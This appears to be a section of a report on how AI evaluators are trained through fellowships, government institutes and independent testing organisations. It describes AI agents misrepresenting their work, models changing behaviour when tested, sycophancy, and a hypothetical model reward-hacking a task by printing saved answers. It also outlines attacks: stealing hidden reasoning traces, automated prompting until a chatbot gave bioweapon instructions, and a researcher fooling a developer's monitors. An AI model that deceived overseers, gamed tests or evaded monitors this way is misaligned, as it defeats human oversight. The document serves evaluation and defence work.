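The clearest examples of fellowships that train evaluators directly are several MATS streams with mentors from UK AISI. Cozmin Ududec, who heads the institute's science of evaluation team and used to co-lead its pre-release testing team, offered one of them. The science of evaluation is research on how to make tests more accurate and how to interpret their results. MATS's *Coz Ududec* page lists ideas such as forecasting when models will cross a dangerous level of ability, building tools to analyse transcripts, and measuring partial progress on tasks that models still fail.

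The last of these uses hints. Suppose two models both fail a ten-step hacking task, but one can finish it after a single hint and the other needs seven. A pass-or-fail score gives both models zero, but the number of hints shows that the first is much closer to having the full ability. The hint count is far more useful to a government that wants warning before a model can carry out an attack alone. A fellow who develops such a method also has to decide what counts as one hint and check that the hints help different models equally.

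A second group of streams focuses on red-teaming. All six mentors on MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* page work at UK AISI. Their fellows choose from project directions such as automating attacks on the safeguards that stop people misusing a model, testing whether a monitoring system would catch an AI agent working against its users, and making automated auditing tools more realistic so that they measure propensities better. Mentors help define the project, then fellows choose their own approach and meet with their mentors weekly.

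MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* page describes three earlier projects more fully. In one, the fellow measures how far AI agents misrepresent their own work on long, difficult tasks. This resembles the receipts exercise from the bootcamp section but is much harder. The fellow has to compare the agent's final report with a log of what it did, which may be very long, and has to do this at scale, probably by using other models for much of the checking. The tasks also have to get harder as models improve. A better model can complete the old tasks honestly, so a falling rate of misrepresentation may only mean that the tasks have become too easy.

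Another project examines evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by asking the model, searching its written reasoning, or looking for signs in its internal activity. The fellow compares these methods and checks whether a model can change its behaviour in a test without writing that it has noticed the test. If it can, a transcript that doesn't mention the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

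Jacob Merizian's stream studies groups of agents. One question on MATS's *Jacob Merizian* page is whether several agents could together cause harm through steps that each look harmless. Merizian offers more than two hours of individual meetings a week, at least twice the MATS minimum.

These projects train fellows in elicitation and transcript analysis, which the courses described earlier teach little or not at all. But none of the UK AISI project lists mentions human baselines, and the projects are research on methods rather than live tests of unreleased models. Fellows therefore learn from people who have privileged access, but probably don't get it themselves.

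Fellowships seem to turn capable researchers and engineers into evaluators, and the "newcomers" among them are mostly new to the subject, not to research. The criteria for the red-teaming streams include experience with large language models and strong technical foundations in machine learning, ideally including code written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, or in Inspect. The alignment stream also lists earlier work on alignment evaluations or red-teaming. Merizian's list starts with a contribution to an ambitious research project in any field. An older page, MATS's *AI Evaluations*, suggests that fellows of Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, should have about 1,000 hours of Python experience. ARENA could give someone practice with Inspect, but not this kind of track record.

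### Two finished projects

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page features one paper that is entirely a propensity evaluation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), co-written by MATS fellow Meg Tong, tested whether AI assistants tell users what they want to hear. The researchers gave five leading assistants of the time four kinds of free-form writing task, and all five were consistently sycophantic.

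They then looked for the cause. Developers had trained these assistants partly on people's judgements of which answer was better, so the researchers analysed existing records of such judgements. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The researchers also tested preference models, which learn to predict people's choices and are then used to train assistants. Both people and preference models sometimes rated a convincingly written sycophantic answer above a correct one. When answers were selected for high scores from the preference models, they were sometimes less truthful. Besides measuring the behaviour, the project gave developers a likely cause to address. The models it tested are now long out of date, but fellows can still follow its method in their own projects.

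The other paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), is closer to red-teaming. Developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from customers by returning it as encrypted text, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. The MATS fellows Alexander Panfilov and Joachim Schaeffer and their co-authors found that these encrypted blocks also worked in other users' sessions and with other models from the same developer. They gave a strong model's block to a weaker, less protected model, which wrote out the hidden reasoning in plain text. The attack worked on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google systems. From 315,320 blocks that people had posted in public code repositories, the researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. They disclosed the flaw to the companies and proposed fixes. They did this work from outside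 the three companies, using services sold to customers.

### Mentors who work at frontier developers

The main objection to fellowships as a source of independent evaluators is that some mentors work for frontier developers. Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, for example, who co-wrote the sycophancy paper, both work at Anthropic and mentor for MATS. Fellows who learn from such mentors count as trained outside a developer if the test is who employs them, but not if the test is who mentors them.

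The share of MATS mentors who work at frontier developers is only partly clear, because MATS names each mentor's employer but does not seem to publish totals. Its page for the summer 2026 *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists 13 mentors, 11 from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. If all of them took part, they made up about 13% of that cohort's planned 100 mentors. The share from all frontier developers was almost certainly higher, because MATS also has mentors from Google DeepMind. In autumn 2026 the successor stream had 11 mentors, all from Anthropic.

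The developer's influence on these streams extends beyond the weekly meeting. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, Anthropic starts with a session where researchers pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and state their preferences. From the second week, each works under whoever pitched the assigned project. Anthropic also designed a take-home test for applicants to the summer 2026 stream. Developers' staff have also had some say over who becomes a mentor. The 12 advisers who rated 87 prospective mentors for MATS's winter 2024–25 program included members of developers' safety teams.

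This could affect an evaluator's later work in two ways. Someone who has learned from Anthropic which failures are worth measuring may look for the same failures when testing Anthropic's models, and miss whatever Anthropic misses. Also, if Ines, the hypothetical evaluator from the first section, has to write a critical report on a model her former mentor helped build, she may soften it without meaning to, especially if she still relies on that mentor for references. MATS says that fellows from the Anthropic stream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research (a non-profit) or OpenAI.

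Mentors who work for developers can teach fellows how companies train and protect models. This knowledge is hard to get elsewhere, and an evaluator who has it will write better tests. These mentors can also help fellows get resources. Dan Valentine, a former fellow, recalled that Perez got his group access to more models and to large amounts of computing. Fellows with such mentors don't always go on to work for developers. Hobbhahn was a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger, whom MATS lists as an Anthropic researcher, and went on to lead Apollo Research, which he says "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

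But Valentine's example also shows the limits of fellowships as training for independent evaluators. A fellow whose results depend on a developer's computing power has learned to work with resources that an independent organisation may not have, and Valentine now works at Anthropic.

For evaluation in particular, the more persuasive reply is that fellows have other options. MATS lists all eight mentors in the UK AISI streams described above under capability and propensity evaluations, compared with five of the 11 in the autumn Anthropic stream. (The UK AISI streams may not all have run in the same cohort.) MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page describes a stream led by a METR researcher, with projects such as testing whether agents will sabotage a product and evade monitoring. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* page lists winter 2027 streams from UK AISI's control team and from the non-profits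 Transluce and Redwood Research. UK AISI also tests frontier models before release, so its staff have much of the practical knowledge that makes developers' mentors attractive.

The objection is therefore serious for individual fellows, but less so for fellowships in general. An applicant who wants to learn evaluation from people outside the developers can choose to apply only to streams those people mentor, though this lowers the chance of getting in. An independent testing organisation could deal with much of the remaining risk by asking new staff who their mentors were and temporarily keeping them off tests of models from those mentors' employers. MATS could help by publishing how many fellows are mentored by staff from each employer. This would be more informative than the number of mentors, because some mentors take one fellow and others take several.

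### Other fellowships

The table compares MATS with five other fellowships that can train evaluators. SPAR is remote, LASR Labs and Pivotal are in London, ERA is in Cambridge, England, and Astra is in Berkeley. The terms for LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and Astra are approximate and date from 2025. They may well have changed, given that MATS's stipend rose by 28% between summer 2026 and winter 2027.

| Fellowship | Length | Usual level | Pay | Evaluation content |
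|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks full-time, often plus 6–12 months | Strong research or engineering record | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Several streams devoted to it |
| SPAR | About three months, part-time | Students to professionals | No stipend | Depends on the project |
| LASR Labs | About 13 weeks, full-time | Strong technical skills | About £11,000 in all | Depends on the project; small teams each write a technical paper |
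| Pivotal | About nine weeks, full-time | Early-career researchers, technical or policy | About £6,000–8,000 in all | Depends on the mentor |
| ERA | About 8–10 weeks, full-time | Early-career researchers, technical or policy | Paid, with housing | Depends on the mentor; more weight on governance |
| Astra | Three to six months, full-time | Experienced researchers and engineers | About $8,400 a month | Depends on the mentor |

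None of these programmes is mainly about evaluation, so the choice of mentor matters more than the choice of programme. The same people often mentor in several programmes. Asa Cooper Stickland, one of the six UK AISI red-team mentors, has mentored for MATS, SPAR and Pivotal, so fellows in different programmes could have learned from the same evaluator. Giorgi Giglemiani, another of the six, did research at LASR Labs before joining the institute, but it was on the internal workings of models rather than evaluation.

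SPAR is the easiest to expand. It took about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS, according to a comment on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The commenter pointed out that a remote programme with no stipend can grow more easily. Part-time, unpaid work also suits students and people who cannot leave a job, but it leaves less time for the slow parts of an evaluation, such as reading hundreds of transcripts. Many people use SPAR as a first step. MATS recommends SPAR to applicants for research experience and ARENA for technical skill, so a future evaluator may go through two or three programmes before getting a first job in the field.

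## How do government AI institutes train their own evaluators?

Some people get their first evaluation job at a government AI institute. UK AISI mostly hires people who can already do research or engineering with AI models, and they appear to learn the rest by testing new models with experienced colleagues. The institute has published a lot about who it wants to hire but very little about how it trains new staff.

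### Whom UK AISI hires

UK AISI started by hiring experienced researchers. Its chair reported in *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) that it had taken on 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. Its senior recruits included two people from frontier developers, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth's main measure of the team was its total years of frontier AI experience, which grew from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. A researcher with ten years' experience adds ten to that total on joining, while a new graduate adds about one for each year of work. Hiring experienced people made sense for a body that had already begun testing unreleased models, but the measure gave managers little reason to take on people who needed training.

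Job advertisements from the time are consistent with this. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, advertised for people to build and lead whole teams, and for research engineers and scientists to work in them. Another of its 2024 advertisements offered £85,000 to £135,000 for a post of 12 to 24 months. For one senior research post, AISI would take existing civil servants only on loan, and staff of certain other public bodies only on secondment. These arrangements brought people in from elsewhere in government rather than sending the institute's own staff away for training. Members of Parliament also concentrated on hiring. In May 2024 a Commons committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to help it recruit, Research Professional News reported.

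The AI Security Institute's technical staff has since more than quadrupled, to over 100 in June 2026 by the institute's own count. A month earlier, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. These figures are hard to reconcile because the institute also employs policy and operations staff. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a growing team but gives no number.

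The AI Security Institute now also recruits at lower levels. Its advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, invited applications at junior, senior, staff and principal level, with most salaries between £65,000 and £145,000. But "junior" probably means early in a research career, not new to research, since the examples of relevant experience include hands-on research with language models and papers at leading conferences. Applicants don't need everything on the list. They could face six stages of selection, including a research interview and a technical assessment.

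Xander Davies leads the institute's red team at 25, which shows how far a young researcher can advance there. The New York Times reports that, after attending Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He is only one case, and the institute does not seem to publish how many of its staff came from developers, universities or training programmes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the mix has changed.

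Entry may also have become harder during autumn 2026. In October, the AI Security Institute had eight openings, of which four were invitations to express interest and three were for leads or a senior engineer. By late November, its *Careers* page listed no technical openings.

### What new staff learn, and how

According to the careers page, staff get five days off and an annual stipend for learning and development, plus money for conferences and outside collaborations. Five days is as long as ARENA's evaluation week, and staff could presumably spend them on any relevant subject.

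Neither the careers page nor the red-team advertisement describes an induction course, rotation between teams, a supervised first test or any assessment of new staff. The advertisement says people can alternate between research and engineering, but this is a choice of work within one team. It also says strong candidates want to improve the team through mentoring, so some mentoring probably happens, but there is no sign of a formal scheme. The careers page mentions secondments and consulting contracts only to warn that benefits may differ. UK AISI may well have a good internal induction, as many employers of its size do, but there is no public evidence of one.

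The institute clearly has a steady supply of live tests. Beaumont reports that its technical team had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. The red team also broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The team shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

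A new member of that team could see an attack, a report and a repair within weeks, whereas a MATS fellow usually spends three months on one project. UK AISI also has colleagues approve the experiments and a draft report in advance, which should give newcomers detailed criticism of their plans. This is an inference from how the institute works, because it has not described how new staff join a test. Speed may also get in the way of teaching. Anthropic gave the institute access to its Mythos model in April 2026, and the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. With so little time, the quickest approach is to give each job to someone who already knows how to do it.

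On-the-job learning depends on who else is there. The red-team advertisement promises colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which gives newcomers a way to learn how developers work without a mentor whom a developer currently employs. Some of the senior people who built the institute have since moved on, however. The careers page now describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Leung was to step back from her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). (Pay and departures come up again in a later section.)

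Hogarth reported in 2024 that more than 20 outside organisations, including Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, were also helping to build the institute's tests. These partners gave the institute expertise it lacked, but staff who receive a finished test get less practice in task design than staff who write one.

### A six-month residency

One post at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence*, looks like training. The institute advertised six months' work, probably starting in late 2025, for a total package of £65,000. The team studies how AI systems change people's attitudes and behaviour, often through randomised trials. The resident would design and run studies with the institute's research scientists. The institute recommended the post to recent master's graduates and early doctoral students.

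The residency comes closer to teaching human baselines than the courses or the UK AISI fellowship projects do, although a persuasion trial is quite different from a timed coding task. But the institute wanted applicants who had already planned and run human experiments, worked on evaluations and learned advanced statistical modelling. It encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every criterion. The resident would mostly have been improving existing skills, and the advertisement did not promise a job at the end.

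A residency in one team is also much smaller than the MATS streams that UK AISI staff lead, so the institute may well train more future evaluators by hosting outside fellows than through junior posts like this.

### What other institutes' staff have practised

Government institutes also learn from one another. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published three joint testing exercises. The institutes differ greatly in resources. The New York Times reports that CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026 and is smaller than UK AISI, which has £360 million in government backing (the newspaper does not say over how many years). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, but finds no public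 record of dedicated computing.

Adan and colleagues classified what every institute did in all three exercises. The report on the first exercise, in November 2024, names only its leaders: the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. The table covers the other two.

| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Led and ran the cybersecurity tests | Led the cybersecurity strand and ran tests |
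| Singapore | Led the multilingual strand and ran its main tests | Led the data-leakage and fraud strand and ran its main tests |
| Japan | Co-led the multilingual strand; ran its own tests | Translated and labelled; checked English labels |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cybersecurity tests; checked English labels |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; labelled French results | Supplied tasks; ran its own variation |
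| South Korea | Translated and labelled | Ran its own variations; analysed cybersecurity results |
| EU AI Office | Commented on the analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | Translated and labelled Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and labelled; analysed cybersecurity results |
| Kenya | Labelled Kiswahili results | Wrote ten fraud tasks; labelled; analysed cybersecurity results |
| United States (CAISI) | Commented on the cybersecurity analysis | Did not take part, but others used its code |

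### Inside the third exercise

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Its main purpose was to learn how to test agents, not to rank them, so the models are anonymous (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

The strand that Singapore led tested agents in three kinds of situation. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In the rest, the request was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. The agents' tools only simulated real actions, so a mistake could not hurt anyone.

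Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, Moonshot, then sent the other institutes the results, instructions for labelling them and a tool that calculated the scores. Each institute labelled results in one to three languages. Its annotators read each transcript in full, decided whether the agent had passed, and recorded whether it had invented facts or contradicted itself, which helps separate an unsafe agent from an incompetent one. Two AI models judged the same transcripts. After feedback on the previous exercise, Singapore kept the models' verdicts out of the main labelling sheet to avoid swaying the annotators.

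One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, depending on the language. When an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators marked it as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some of the AI judges passed it. Working through such cases is good practice in reading transcripts. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another and had to discuss, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such questions before testing starts.

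The cybersecurity strand gave more institutes experience of running models. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two models on CAISI's version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and on 79 tasks from Intercode, an easier benchmark. They first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then changed particular settings to see how they affected the results.

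One result is a useful lesson for a new evaluator. "Model E" ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, so the obvious conclusion was that the limit was too low. But doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate. To find a sensible limit, the institutes recalculated the results for many smaller ones. For a limit of $L$ tokens, the estimated success rate over $N$ runs was

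$$\hat{s}(L) = \frac{\text{runs that succeeded using at most } L \text{ tokens}}{N}$$

On both benchmarks, extra tokens brought little benefit beyond about one million. Model E was mostly wasting its additional tokens on approaches that did not work. This calculation needs only the logs of finished runs, so an institute with very little computing power could do it. (It assumes that an agent would behave the same way under a smaller limit, which may not hold if the agent knows how many tokens it has left.)

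UK AISI also contributed HiBayES, its framework for statistical analysis. Ten attempts at one task tend to resemble one another, like the question variations in the receipts exercise, so the HiBayES model estimates a separate effect for each task. Leaving out the terms for tokens, tools and prompts, it has roughly this form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + u + m + c_m T$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $b$ is how easy the benchmark is, $u$ is how easy the task is compared with others in that benchmark, and $m$ is the model's ability. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and $c_m$ is the effect of temperature on that model. Without the temperature term, the formula is very close to the Rasch model that Stanford teaches.

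The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no clear difference, and a higher temperature hurt Model E but not Model F. (The shorter account in the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* swaps the two models.) Ten attempts per task gave little more certainty than five. The transcripts also showed that the agents encountered faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the success rates may have been too low.

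### Do methods reach the smaller teams?

Some of the work that government AI institutes do together trains their staff. Staff at smaller institutes used labelling instructions, software and statistical methods that larger ones had developed, and they had colleagues to discuss hard cases with. Larger institutes learned too. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's readers could catch errors that an English-speaking team would have missed.

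The main limit is that many participants did not run the models. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran and scored them using its own platform and methods. The exercise gave Kenyan staff practice in task design and reading transcripts, but probably not in agent set-up or elicitation. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. National income alone does not explain this, since Canada is rich. The records cannot show whether either institute wanted a larger role, and reports may leave out some of what participants did.

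There are some signs of progress. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office have no recorded model runs in February 2025, but all three ran tests in July. Australia ran tests in both exercises, before it opened its own AI security centre in 2026. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reports that the South Korean and Singaporean institutes completed a separate test in January 2026 of whether agents leak data during routine office work. These results are consistent with institutes learning from the exercises, but the institutes may already have had the skills and taken on different jobs the second time. Nobody seems to have tested staff before and after the exercises.

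Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. This would train staff better than labelling alone, because they would have to deal with broken tools and failed runs themselves. An institute with little computing power could start by rerunning perhaps a tenth of the tasks on a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and comparing its results with the leader's. Both teams could then investigate any large difference.

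The network had not published a fourth exercise by October 2026, but its members met in Seoul that July. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the meeting took place as the network completed its first best-practice guide, and that UK AISI presented a new Engineering Playbook there. Written guidance can reach many more people than a joint exercise, including students and evaluators outside government, but readers have nobody to check their labels or ask them why a run failed.

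## How do independent testing organisations train people on the job?

Independent testing organisations train people mainly by giving them paid work and checking the results. METR, the best documented of them, takes few complete beginners. It judges applicants on what they can already do, and some contract work that used to be open to newcomers now requires experience.

The organisations are also small, which limits how many people their senior staff can supervise. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, reported that METR had 35 staff in August. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it wanted to be many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find enough people. In late November, METR named 27 technical and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff, so it has probably grown a little. Apollo Research's *About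 Apollo* features eight staff but does not give a staff total or mention entry requirements or trainee posts.

The table shows the main entry routes. The third column is partly inference, because the organisations describe the work in much more detail than the training.

| Role | What the person does | What it can teach | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work trial | Short paid tests, then about two days in the office | What the organisation considers good work | The staff who are hiring |
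| Human baseliner | Timed attempts at tasks written for AI agents | How a task looks to whoever has to solve it | METR, using the task's scoring rules |
| Task-writer | Designs, programs and documents a task | Task design and closing loopholes | Another person who tries the task, then METR |
| Contract engineer | Builds and maintains the systems that run agents | Agent set-up and containment | Presumably staff engineers |
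| Research assistant | Writes tasks, tries agent designs, reviews runs | Most steps of an evaluation | Evaluation researchers |
| Visitor | Works on a project with another organisation's team | Methods and systems that outsiders rarely see | The host, the home organisation or both |

### Work trials and junior posts

METR assesses candidates "primarily through work tests", according to its March 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Its hiring process can include a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, and METR generally pays for the tests and the trial. A general-interest form from 2023, still on its job board in June 2026, describes a longer trial, ideally one to four weeks. In four weeks, a candidate could build a task, get feedback on it and build a better one. The current trial gives candidates time to show their skills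 but hardly enough to learn new ones, so it is more for selecting people than training them.

METR (2026) had two technical jobs on that board in June, neither of them junior, with base salaries of about $286,000 to $503,000. The cloud engineer job required at least eight years' professional experience. The other was a broad research and engineering post, mainly for the team that runs evaluations. It required no minimum years of experience, but METR wanted people who knew how frontier machine-learning projects succeed and fail and who could lead large ones from idea to delivery.

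METR used to have something closer to an apprenticeship. *METR is hiring*, a recruitment post from soon after the organisation changed its name from ARC Evals, advertised for research assistants to support the researchers who ran evaluations. The assistants would design and program tasks, test different agent designs and review how the agents performed. According to the post, many of the assistants from earlier that year had already become full-time researchers, but it doesn't give a number, and METR had a reason to make the job sound promising. Still, an assistant who did all of this work would have practised most of the steps of an evaluation under professional evaluators.

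More recently, METR has hired people who learned to do research elsewhere. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR says it recruited excellent researchers, including some from top PhD programmes, and moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time roles. A new PhD graduate has already spent years designing experiments and having a supervisor criticise them, so METR's team of 35 has to teach only what is particular to AI evaluation, which is much less work.

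### Contract work

Working as a human baseliner has probably been the easiest way to get paid by METR. In early 2025, METR's advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour for timed attempts at tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Applicants did not need formal credentials. METR paid them to try a sample task, which could take from 15 minutes to eight hours, and selected people by how well they did. Baseliners could search the internet but could not use language models.

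The bonuses rewarded speed because METR wanted to measure how long the tasks took. If the baseliners took four hours on average, each person who succeeded got an extra $200, and the fastest got a further $400. Someone who finished first in three hours would earn $900 in all. Baseliners learn how much time a vague instruction can waste, which is useful if they later write tasks. But they do not run models or analyse results, so the job on its own teaches only a small part of evaluation.

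People learn more by writing tasks. In December 2023, METR announced a bounty for difficult tasks, open to anyone. According to *Bounty*, METR offered $20 (as a 10% chance of $200) for an idea that it developed into a full specification, and $200 for a good specification. For a working task, it set a base price of three times the estimated cost of paying a person to complete the task.

Under that kind of pricing, a task-writer earns more if the task seems to take longer. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a first-hand account of this problem in HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks. The contributor had to recruit and manage a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. None of METR's own baseliners completed the task, so METR's estimate of its length depended mainly on those reported hours. METR's data listed the easy version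 of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

The contributor trusted the tester but disliked the incentive. The contributor repeated METR's analysis without any estimated tasks and found that the overall trend hardly changed, perhaps because most of those tasks were so hard that no model completed them. The incentive seems to have done little damage to the main result at the time, but it could do more as models start to succeed at long tasks. A newcomer would learn more, and METR would get better data, if the person checking the task had no stake in how long it took.

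By August 2026, task-writing was no longer work for beginners. METR's *Task Development Engineer* advertised a remote contract to write new tasks, check that existing ones were solvable and correctly specified, and baseline and score tasks in the contractor's own field. Applicants needed several years of software engineering on complex projects and experience building hard evaluations. This is probably because models can now do the easier tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it.

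Baselining may become rarer too. A contribution to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that building and baselining tasks will get exponentially harder as the tasks get longer, and suggests that AI models, rather than people, could estimate task lengths. This would save a lot of money, since METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining by the time of its original time-horizon paper. It would also remove one of the few paid jobs in evaluation that someone can get by solving a sample problem.

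METR's contract engineers work on the systems that run its tests. An evaluation can involve many thousands of containers (isolated software environments) running at once, and when one fails, someone has to work out whether the fault lies with the agent, the task or the platform. An engineer who does this for months learns thoroughly how agents are set up, and METR can assess the engineer for much longer than in a two-day trial. METR does not report how many contractors it has moved into permanent jobs.

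### A newcomer's first task

Ines, the hypothetical evaluator who came through a bootcamp and a fellowship, spends her first month at a testing organisation building a task. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A trainee wants to measure whether an agent can make software more efficient, an ability that would help to automate AI research. She writes a program that takes ten minutes to find duplicate customer records in a large file. The agent has to cut this to under 30 seconds without changing the result. A scorer runs the agent's program, times it and compares its output with the correct answer. In designing this test, the trainee practises choosing a task that represents the ability she cares about and has a result that a program can check.

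A colleague then tries the task. In METR's *Task template*, written for an older format, the writer programs the task, writes tests for it, has someone try it in a quality-assurance run and documents what happened. Ines's colleague loses an hour because the instructions don't specify whether the duplicates have to stay in their original order. Ines had thought the task was hard, but part of the difficulty came from unclear instructions. She learns to distinguish the two and rewrites the instructions.

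Next, five engineers attempt the task with a limit of eight hours. Three succeed, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and two run out of time. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times:

$$(2 \times 3 \times 4.5)^{1/3} = 3 \text{ hours}$$

This average leaves out the two people who found the task hardest. Even if both had finished at exactly eight hours, the mean for all five would be 4.4 hours, so the true figure for this group is higher. Ines has to decide whether the two failures reflect a difficult task, unsuitable engineers or another fault in the instructions, and she cannot do so from the average.

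The HCAST contributor gives an extreme example of the problem, in which one task takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another takes them between 1 and 100, with every length equally likely. Without a time limit, the geometric means would be about 5 and 39 hours. With an eight-hour limit, the geometric mean of the successful attempts is about 4 hours for both tasks, and only the success rates differ, at 78% and 7%. A careful evaluator therefore reports how many people failed as well as how long the others took.

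Ines then runs a model on the task six times, and it passes five. The model normally passes about half of all three-hour tasks, so it would pass at least five of six runs by luck about one time in nine. A busy evaluator might accept that score, but Ines reads the transcripts. In four of the five passes, the model's program checks whether it has received the file that came with the task and, if so, prints a saved answer. Her scorer used that same file, so printing a saved answer scored as well as a fast program would. Only one of the six runs was a real success, and Ines learns from this to examine good results as closely as bad ones.

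Ines changes the scorer so that it creates files the agent has never seen. The model now passes two runs out of six. But the human baseline came from the old scorer, so she also tests the engineers' programs on the new files. The 2-hour program fails because its author had assumed that no customer appeared more than twice, which happened to be true of the original file. Two of the engineers' successes remain, and the baseline rises to about 3.7 hours. At this stage, an evaluator has to judge which earlier results a repair has made unusable. Ines also keeps the four cheating transcripts as evidence of the model's propensities.

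Faults like these are common in professional work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it generally changed or removed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was easy to "reward-hack", meaning an agent could score highly without doing the work. Ines's task had at least two of these faults. She could have read about them in an hour, but finding them in her own work will probably make her check for them more carefully.

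### From fellowships to new testing organisations

Apollo Research is an example of how a training programme can produce new employers of evaluators as well as individual evaluators. Marius Hobbhahn had done a doctorate in machine learning and some independent research when he joined the MATS fellowship in the winter of 2022–23. His published work there was mostly about the internals of models rather than testing their behaviour. He credits MATS with helping to form Apollo's founding team. In a testimonial for MATS, he wrote that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the fellowship let his team watch one another's research progress "without having to commit to anything in particular".

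Apollo Research started in London with plans to test models for deception and to act as an external auditor for the companies building them. It announced that it had some starter funding, could use another $4–6 million and would begin hiring once it had closed that funding gap. Rethink Priorities, a non-profit, served as its legal host. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later recommended a grant of about $2.2 million. By 2024 Apollo Research was testing OpenAI's o1 model before release, and in 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major developers. It is now a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose) and has opened an office in San Francisco.

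Hobbhahn's testimonial appears on MATS's promotional page, so it is not neutral, but he is well placed to know how he met his colleagues. The fellowship was only one of several things the organisation needed. Another was funding, without which the founders might well have taken jobs elsewhere.

PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for red-teaming models, has a similar history. Its co-founder Quentin Feuillade-Montixi had no academic background when he joined MATS. He then worked as a contractor for METR, where he evaluated GPT-4 before its release without having held a permanent job in the field. He started PRISM Eval afterwards and has since begun another company, WeaveMind, so founders, like other staff, may not stay in evaluation for long.

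### What requires privileged access

A newcomer can learn most of the steps in Ines's example with public models. Inspect and Hawk are free, friends can serve as baseliners, and any model that can act as an agent will produce transcripts worth reading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions MALT, a published dataset of agent behaviour that threatens the integrity of evaluations, such as cheating. A student could use it to practise telling such runs from ordinary ones.

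Other parts of the job depend on access to developers' systems. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past the software that monitors real ones. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the attempts almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard, because they do much of their planning in writing that a monitor can read. An outsider who practised on a homemade monitor would not learn how a developer's real one fails.

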